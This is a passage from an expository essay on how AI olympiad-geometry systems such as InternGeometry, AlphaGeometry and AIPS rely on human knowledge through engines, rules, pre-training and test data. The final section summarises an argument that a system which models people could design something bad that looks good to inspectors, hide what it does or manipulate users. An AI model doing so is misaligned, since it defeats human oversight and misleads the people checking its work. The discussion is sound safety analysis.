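InternGeometry, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities, relies on human material more than the others do. In *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025) started from InternThinker-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. InternGeometry works as an agent. At each step, the model reasons in ordinary language, then either adds a point or proposes an intermediate statement for the engine to prove. The engine reports whether this worked, and the model uses the result to decide what to do next. An attempt can last 200 steps, so the program shortens the record of earlier steps to help the model keep track.

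In the first stage of training, the team used a language model to translate existing problems into a formal language, which gave about 7,000 problems with worked solution attempts. After fine-tuning on these, the system solved 22 of the 50 problems in IMO-AG-50. The second stage was reinforcement learning on about 6,000 synthetic problems. A step earned a reward only if the attempt ended in a complete proof and the step was useful, for example because the proof used the added point. This stage raised the score to 44, counting a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts succeeded.

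The difficulty of the synthetic problems was important. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same problem several times, and training favours the attempts that did better than average. If they all fail, there is nothing to learn from the comparison, and the same is true if they all succeed. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The reward is 1 or 0, its average is *p* and its standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Measured in standard deviations, the average distance of a reward from the mean is

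2*p*(1 − *p*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)) = 2√(*p*(1 − *p*))

This is largest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals 1. At *p* = 0.02 it is 0.28. The program therefore generates problems with longer proofs when the average reward is above 0.5, and problems with shorter proofs when it is below.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the system with parts of its training or its method removed:

| Version | Solved out of 50 |
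|---|---|
| Full system | 44 |
| First training stage only | 22 |
| Reinforcement learning on hard problems only | 24 |
| Reinforcement learning on easy problems only | 29 |
| The same problems without the gradual increase in difficulty | 38 |
| Adds points but can't propose intermediate statements | 35 |
| The same, and without reasoning in ordinary language | 23 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to the role of human text. Without reasoning in words, the model solves 12 fewer problems, and it presumably learned to reason this way largely from human writing. But reasoning also gives the model more computation before each step, so the drop may not be due to missing knowledge.

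Zhao and colleagues emphasise that InternGeometry needed only 13,000 training examples, 0.004% of AG2's 300 million. The percentage is correct, but the comparison is misleading for several reasons.

First, it leaves out what InternThinker-32B had already learned. Zhao and colleagues don't report how much data that earlier training used, but models of this kind typically learn from trillions of tokens, much of it written by people. InternThinker-32B's ability therefore didn't come only from its later training. AG2's models that started from random weights had no comparable earlier training.

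Even leaving aside the earlier training, counting examples is a poor way to compare the two systems' geometry training. InternGeometry's 13,000 examples came to about 1.9 billion tokens of training, or nearly 150,000 tokens each, because each problem can lead to many long attempts. AG2 trained on up to a trillion tokens, only about 3,300 per theorem. Measured in tokens, InternGeometry used about 0.2% as much geometry training as AG2, rather than the 0.004% suggested by the number of examples.

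Finally, AG2 may not have needed all 300 million theorems that its team generated. An early AG2 model, together with the engine, already solved 27 of the 50 problems after training on about a tenth as many tokens as InternGeometry used. AG2 needed far more training to reach its final score, but nobody has published the smallest amount that would have been enough.

InternGeometry also uses a lot of computation on each problem. With 256 attempts of up to 200 steps, it can call its engine 51,200 times, compared with at most 9,248 for AG2's best single search tree. An attempt produces about 90,000 tokens on average, so 256 attempts produce around 23 million. Zhao and colleagues argue that AG2's full ensemble probably made more engine calls than InternGeometry, and that each of InternGeometry's calls takes less computation. Both points are plausible, but AG2's total computation is unknown.

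### What separates scores of 42, 43 and 44

On IMO-AG-50, AG2 solves 42 problems, Seed-Geometry 43 and InternGeometry 44. This order matches how much each system relies on human material, so it's tempting to conclude that human material helps. But the three systems get different results on only five problems, according to the list that Zhao and colleagues give:

| Problem | AG2 | Seed-Geometry | InternGeometry |
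|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, Problem 5 | Solved | Not solved | Solved |
| 2006, Problem 1 | Not solved | Solved | Not solved |
| 2009, Problem 4, second half | Solved | Not solved | Solved |
| 2018, Problem 6 | Not solved | Solved | Solved |
| 2023, Problem 6 | Not solved | Solved | Solved |

Most of these differences probably have more to do with engines and languages than with training. The 2001 and 2009 problems involve finding the size of an angle, and the ByteDance team attribute Seed-Geometry's failures to computation that AG2's algebraic engine may be able to do. The 2006 problem involves proving that one length is at least as great as another, an inequality that AG2's language can't express. The main geometric step is to show that a point P must lie on the circle through B, C and the incentre. An engine can prove this, and the inequality then follows by a short argument, so Seed-Geometry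 may have received credit for the geometric part.

That leaves Problem 6 of 2018 and Problem 6 of 2023, the only two that AG2 attempted but didn't solve. InternGeometry's proof of the 2018 problem uses a pair of isogonal conjugates. In a triangle, these are two points such that, at each corner, the lines to them are mirror images in the angle bisector. InternGeometry found such a pair in a quadrilateral and then reflected one point in all four sides. Zhao and colleagues write that most people solved this problem with inversion, trigonometry or complex numbers, so the model doesn't seem to have copied a standard solution. Human text may have helped it find these points, but the team had also added theorems to its engine, and Seed-Geometry can construct an isogonal conjugate in a single step.

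The 44 problems that InternGeometry solves are exactly those that AG2's language can express, and Zhao and colleagues regard the other six as largely outside pure geometry. The test can therefore now barely distinguish the strongest systems. IMO-AG-30 cannot distinguish them at all, because AG2, TongGeometry, Seed-Geometry and InternGeometry all solve every problem in it.

Contamination is another difficulty, because solutions to these olympiad problems have been online for years and a general model has probably been trained on many of them. Zhao and colleagues don't report checking either the base model's training text or their 7,000 translated problems for overlap with the test. The engine still requires a proof, but having memorized the right auxiliary point would help a great deal. InternGeometry's success on Problem 2 of 2025 is less open to this objection, though AG2, Seed-Geometry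 and HAGeo also solve that problem.

### Olympiad geometry in ordinary language

General-purpose language models have now made the geometry engine optional, which still looked far off in late 2024. Zhang and colleagues gave the 30 problems to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and neither model solved any. On the set of 225, the models solved two and six respectively, and some of those answers assumed the well-known theorem they were supposed to prove. The AG2 paper's zero scores for general models date from the same period.

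At the 2025 IMO, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Both lost their seven points on Problem 6, a combinatorics problem, so they got full marks on the geometry problem. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a domain language or a deduction engine. A year earlier, Google DeepMind had needed AG2 to solve the geometry problem and people to translate it into a domain language.

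In July 2026, a large language model from RedNote, a Chinese social media company, became the first AI model to get full marks at the IMO, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) in the South China Morning Post. It therefore lost no marks on geometry. An AFP story published in Brazil by Estado de Minas, *IA alcança humanos e gabarita Olimpíada Internacional de Matemática* (2026), described AI as having caught up with humans.

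These results show that a system can reach this level in geometry without AlphaGeometry's method, but not that human text alone is enough. The companies don't publish their training data, which may include synthetic problems, and reinforcement learning also plays a large part in such models. An olympiad has only one or two geometry problems, so one year's result is a much smaller sample than the 50 in IMO-AG-50. The models could be tested on those older problems too, but the solutions may be in their training data. The models' proofs also need human graders or a separate checker.

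Ju and Dong (2026), in *AI for Mathematics*, note that specialised systems usually need much less data and computing than general models, but rarely work in another field without major changes. AG1's small model, for example, learned only geometry. A general model is far more expensive to train, but it can also do algebra and number theory. Ju and Dong also warn that general models may not match specialised ones on narrow tasks, though this has become hard to defend for olympiad geometry since the perfect score of July 2026.

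## Which human knowledge did synthetic data leave in place?

TongGeometry and InternGeometry openly used human problems or human text, but AG1 used neither. On the day the AG1 paper came out, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote in the Lean community discussion that, as he understood it, AG1's makers had generated 100 million problems "from some basic axioms" and so hadn't trained it on the internet at all. He was right about the internet, but AG1's engine starts from theorems that people selected, not from basic axioms, and its random figures use constructions that people listed.

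"No dependence on human knowledge" therefore bundles together several claims, and only some of them hold:

| Claim | AG1 | AG2 |
|---|---|---|
| No human proofs in training | True | True of the models trained from scratch, probably false of the pre-trained ones |
| No human problems in training | True | The same |
| No human-written text in training | True | True of the models trained from scratch, false of the pre-trained ones |
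| No human-chosen rules, predicates or construction actions | False | False |
| No human-made target or test | False | False, and people used the test problems more during development |

### Proofs, problems and text

All the proofs in AG1's training data came from its engine, and all the theorems came from random figures. Trinh and colleagues found some well-known theorems among them, but the generator had reached those by chance, so the people who published them contributed nothing to the training data.

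AG1's model was not trained on human prose either. Its vocabulary is too small to include much besides point names, predicates and reference numbers. The first three claims therefore hold for AG1 without qualification.

They also hold for the AG2 models that started from random weights. One experiment used theorems in English, but there were about 300 million of them, so a program must have done the translating. The only human wording was a set of fixed phrases such as "are collinear". Bordg (2026), in *The Topological Dual of a Dataset*, calls this kind of translation a change of "font" and argues that nobody should have expected it to affect the results. That seems right, and it means training on English sentences isn't the same as training on what people have written.

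The earlier training of the pre-trained AG2 models presumably included human problems and proofs. If so, none of the three claims holds for these models. The full system that solved 42 problems included such models, so the phrase "without human demonstrations" doesn't apply to that result. Chervonyi and colleagues don't use the phrase in their title, and they describe the pre-trained models openly.

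### Solved olympiad problems as a yardstick

During AG2's training, Chervonyi and colleagues measured the loss on three sets of problems. Two contained synthetic theorems. The third ("imo_eval") contained IMO problems from 2000–2024 that AlphaGeometry had already solved, with full proofs. These proofs were presumably AlphaGeometry's own, so even this set probably contained no human-written proofs. Their main measure of progress was the number of IMO problems that a model solved together with the engine.

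Nothing suggests that the models trained from scratch learned from the olympiad problems used to evaluate them. Measuring the loss on an evaluation set doesn't change a model's parameters. But the developers could act on the results. They compared tokenizers, languages, model sizes and search settings by their scores on the same problems that they used for the final result.

The AG2 paper shows results for about 15 combinations of search settings with a single search tree. Choosing one of 15 options can convey at most log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits of information about the test, while picking one useful point from 32 suggestions takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits. By this estimate, the choice of search settings couldn't have supplied even one auxiliary point for one problem.

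Each such choice, though, can favour a version that happens to suit these 50 problems, and the effects of many choices can add up. AG2's score may therefore be slightly higher than it would be on new problems of the same difficulty. The shortlist problems were harder, so AG2's result on them, 20 out of 30, doesn't show whether the score is inflated.

This dependence on human problems is weak compared with training on them. The problems had a larger effect on the design of the language. Chervonyi and colleagues explain several of AG2's new predicates by citing IMO problems that AG1 couldn't express. For example, they refer to the 2024 problem when introducing linear equations of angles and distances. People studied olympiad problems and changed the system to match, which generating more random figures could not have done. IMO-AG-30 influenced AG1's language in the same way, but AG1's makers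 didn't tune the model's training settings.

### The building blocks

Sicca and colleagues describe the predicates as the engine's most fundamental notions. If one is missing, the engine may be unable to answer an easy question. They found that AG1 couldn't answer a question asking for the third angle of a triangle given the other two. Its algebraic reasoning could easily work out the angle, but its language had no working way to ask for it. They describe AG1 as "overfitting" olympiad geometry compared with plane geometry in general. They use the word loosely, because the narrowness comes from AG1's hand-built language and rules, not its training data.

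The construction actions contain human knowledge too. AG1's generator chose among them uniformly at random, but the list included the incentre, the excentre and the centroid, which geometers named because they appear in many theorems. With the centroid on the list, the generator could construct it in one random choice. A generator that could only place points on lines and circles would have to construct two midpoints of a triangle's sides, join each to the opposite corner and mark where the lines cross, all by chance.

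The rules people chose for the engine also affected what the language model could learn, even though no person labelled its training examples. If AG1's rules had included the altitude theorem, the pruning step would have removed E, the foot of one altitude, as unnecessary. The model would then have learned nothing about adding E from the same random figure.

### What the rules put out of reach

The engine has proved every synthetic theorem, so more data can't take the system beyond the engine's rules. For example, if the formal language can't express "less than" in a conclusion, none of the 300 million training theorems will conclude that one length is less than another.

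The two problems that AG2 attempted but didn't solve were Problem 6 of 2018 and Problem 6 of 2023. Chervonyi and colleagues list inversion, projective geometry and the radical axis as the missing techniques. When two circles cross, their radical axis is the line through the crossing points. A contestant can cite in one line the standard theorem that the radical axes of three circles, taken in pairs, meet at one point unless they are parallel.

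Without the theorem, we have to prove its conclusion for the figure at hand. Suppose circles 1 and 2 cross at A and B, circles 1 and 3 at C and D, and circles 2 and 3 at E and F. Let the lines AB and CD meet at P. We want to show that P also lies on EF.

1. A, B, C and D lie on circle 1. The triangles PAC and PDB are therefore similar, which gives PA·PB = PC·PD.
2. Add a point F′ where the line PE meets circle 2 again. In the same way, PA·PB = PE·PF′.
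3. Now PC·PD = PE·PF′, so the triangles PCE and PF′D are similar, and C, D, E and F′ lie on a circle. Since circle 3 is the only circle through C, D and E, F′ is on circle 3.
4. F′ is on circles 2 and 3 but isn't E, so it must be F. The line PE therefore passes through F.

This route needs an extra point and a proof that two names refer to the same point. A longer problem might need the theorem several times, each time with new points. Circles that don't cross also have a radical axis, but the four steps don't cover that case. The general definition compares PO² − r² for the two circles, where P is a point, O is the circle's centre and r is its radius. Squares of lengths aren't linear, so the engine's algebraic reasoning can't handle them, just as AG1's engine couldn't use Pythagoras' theorem.

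Inequalities are further out of reach, because AG2 can't even state them as goals. An appendix to the AG2 paper lists rules that the engine would need, and there are about 80 of them. That is nearly twice the 43 rules that Crisostomo counted in the whole of AG1. Here are four, in words:

| If | Then |
|---|---|
| AB is longer than AC | The angle at C is larger than the angle at B |
| A, B and C are any three points | AB + BC is at least AC |
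| I is the incentre of triangle ABC | I is inside the triangle |
| The angles at B and C are acute, and X is the foot of the altitude from A | X is between B and C |

A person reads the last two directly from a drawing. DDAR similarly checks conditions of position numerically. With these rules, it could prove some of those conditions instead, which would also make its existing proofs less dependent on one drawing.

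Adding the rules probably wouldn't be enough, because DDAR's algebra works by subtracting equations, and inequalities can't be subtracted like that. Both 1 < 2 and 1 < 5 are true, but subtracting the second from the first gives 0 < −3. Someone would also have to replace or extend the algebraic method. Chervonyi and colleagues called the whole extension a substantial undertaking and left it out of AG2.

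### The same recipe for algebraic inequalities

Trinh and colleagues expected that people would still have to write new rules to apply the method to a new subject, which suggests that synthetic data had not removed the need for human knowledge. They list four things a new subject would need: a representation of its objects, a generator of random premises, an engine and a traceback method. They also write that building a strong engine "requires deep domain expertise".

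A team in Beijing and Singapore tried a similar approach on algebra. *Proving Olympiad Algebraic Inequalities without Human Demonstrations* (Wei, Sun and Wang, 2024) describes AIPS, a program that proves inequalities in three or four variables. The claim to work "without human demonstrations" was also made for AG1, and it is true of AIPS in the same sense, because AIPS generated its own 191,643 training theorems, in eight hours on 32 processors.

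The engine behind those theorems was new and written by hand. It contains six well-known theorems about inequalities, several methods for inequalities in one variable and dozens of rules for rearranging expressions. One of the six is the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, which for three positive numbers gives

x + y + z ≥ 3(xyz)^(1/3)

Take the expression xyz/(x + y + z). The engine first works out that the fraction gets smaller when its denominator gets larger. It then replaces the denominator with the smaller quantity 3(xyz)^(1/3), which makes the fraction larger or leaves it the same:

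xyz/(x + y + z) ≤ (xyz)^(2/3)/3

This is a new theorem with a one-step proof, and the program applies further rules to produce harder ones. Finding where a theorem applies also took expert work. Jensen's inequality, another of the six, holds for any convex function, so the program has to recognise a suitable function inside a long expression. Wei and colleagues wrote special heuristics for this.

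The generator's design also reflects some human taste. It starts from expressions that stay the same when their variables are rotated in a cycle, and it discards inequalities whose two sides can never be equal. Olympiad inequalities often have both this symmetry and a case where equality holds. AG1 did not filter its random theorems for symmetry.

Some of AG1's method didn't carry over to inequalities. A geometry engine eventually runs out of new facts about a figure, but an algebraic expression can be rewritten in endless ways. AIPS therefore works backwards from the goal. To prove that one expression is at most another, it can replace the first with something larger, then try to prove the new inequality. Its neural network scores the open inequalities instead of proposing auxiliary objects, and the program works next on the one that looks easiest to prove.

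Wei and colleagues tested several ways of making that choice, with the same engine, on 20 olympiad problems:

| How the program chooses what to try next | Solved out of 20 |
|---|---|
| In order, with no guidance | 4 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 5 |
| Scores from GPT-4 Turbo | 6 |
| A hand-written measure of how deeply nested the expressions are | 7 |
| A network trained to predict that measure | 7 |
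| The same network after practice on about 1,000 synthetic problems | 10 |

The program practiced on easy problems first, then on harder ones. After each success, it raised its ratings of the inequalities on the path to the proof and lowered its ratings of the others it had tried. With this training it solved ten of the 20 test problems, up from seven with a simple hand-written measure. The gain is small on so few problems but, like AG1's, it required no human proofs.

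AIPS relies on handwritten theorems and matching rules, which take a lot of time to write, and it can't come up with new definitions. The AIPS paper's conclusion describes these limits, but the paragraph before them inaccurately describes the program as working "without human input". Synthetic data replaced the worked examples in the new subject, but people had to supply the rules again.

AG1's approach needed another round of expert work before it could transfer even to a neighbouring part of the same competition, though one project isn't enough to prove that such work is unavoidable.

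### Are the rules like the rules of Go?

A defender of AlphaGeometry could answer that every learner has to be given a definition of its subject. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, and learned to play them by playing against itself. The rules of Go cover how to place stones, when to remove them and how to count the score. They don't specify which moves are good, and AlphaZero learned this without studying any human games. AG1's model had no human examples of auxiliary points either, so if AlphaZero's knowledge of Go counts as its own, AG1's knowledge of where to add points should too.

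This is a good defence of the claim in the title of the AG1 paper. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, the 2017 paper on AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, makes a less careful claim in its title. The comparison also shows why having rules isn't an objection, because without some rules there would be no difference between a proof and a list of guesses.

But DDAR's rules do more than define geometry. The isosceles rule, for example, is a theorem that people proved long ago, and AG1's developers included it for convenience. Removing the rule for capturing stones would make Go a different game, but removing the isosceles rule from AG1's engine would leave the theorem true. The engine would just need the midpoint D again to prove it.

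Several of the people who have worked on the engine describe it this way. Trinh and colleagues write that rules like theirs are at a higher level than the axioms of Tarski or Hilbert, and that provers using such rules can reach more complex theorems. Sicca and colleagues write that the engine operates "not on a purely axiomatic basis" but from a chosen collection of theorems. Bordg calls the rules "curated deductive shortcuts" that the system neither derives nor checks. (Bordg also gives AG1 75 rules, which is the number in Chou, Gao and Zhang's original list.)

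DDAR starts with the circle rule built in, but an engine could start with much less. Tarski's axioms mention only points and two relations between them: one point lies between two others, or two segments have the same length. Someone using these axioms has to define circles and angles before stating the circle rule, and then prove the rule.

A closer equivalent in Go would be to give AlphaZero the rules and a book of standard corner sequences. The program would still have a great deal to learn, and could learn it without seeing a complete human game, but it would not have started from the rules alone.

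The defender can also answer that the shortcuts may not matter much. When Sicca and colleagues added six larger theorems to the engine, it solved no more of the test problems. But the engine already had dozens of useful theorems, so we can't infer from this result what would happen if those were removed. The sources don't report a version of AlphaGeometry that starts from Tarski's axioms. Such a version would almost certainly be much slower, because each application of the circle rule would require a long proof.

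Bordg proposes stating the rules in Lean, assuming them at first and proving them from axioms later. This would be worth doing because it would exclude any false rule, but people would still choose the rules. A system closer to AlphaZero would start from the axioms, identify which of its own theorems it used repeatedly and turn those into rules.

### Knowledge from people and information about people

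The circle rule, which identifies equal angles when four points lie on a circle, came from people but contains no information about them. All the rules and constructions in AG1 together cover a lot of geometry but include almost nothing about how people think, what they want or what persuades them. AG1's model contains just as little information about people, because its training data described only points, lines and circles.

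Human-written mathematics contains geometry, but unlike synthetic data, it also shows what readers find obvious, how authors explain things, which arguments convince people and what mistakes they make. AG2's pre-trained models trained on such text, so they could have learned about its authors and readers as well as about mathematics, but nobody has tested this.

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) explain why this difference matters for the safety of advanced AI. Suppose a very capable system designs a transport network for a city, and people inspect the design before building it. If the system knows nothing about people, a design that looks good to them is fairly strong evidence of a good design, because the system had no way to aim at their approval. If it has learned what people approve of, it may have found a bad design that looks good, so the inspection is a less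 independent check. Knowledge of people also makes programming mistakes more dangerous, since a faulty system could use it to hide what it is doing or to manipulate its users. Kumar and Garrabrant give theorem proving as one example of a task that doesn't require such knowledge.

AG2 itself poses negligible danger, because its language models suggest points in a narrow format and the engine does the deduction. The model pre-trained on human text did no better on its own than the one trained from scratch. For this task, human text therefore added a possible source of information about people without measurably improving the model's own performance. The pre-trained model also contributed to the ensemble, but the size of that contribution is unknown.

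The separation isn't perfect even for AG1. *Thoughts on Human Models* points out that abstract puzzles still carry some information about the people who designed them. One could guess from AG1's list of constructions that its designers cared about incentres and circles, though this is far less information about people than a library of textbooks contains.

Human information is harder to keep out of a system that has to be useful to people. *Thoughts on Human Models* notes that someone must first turn a human request into an exact task, and that this step is difficult to automate without modelling people. Trieu Trinh did it by hand for AG1, so the program never had to interpret a sentence written for students. The fully automated version of AG2 uses Gemini, a model trained on human language, for this step.
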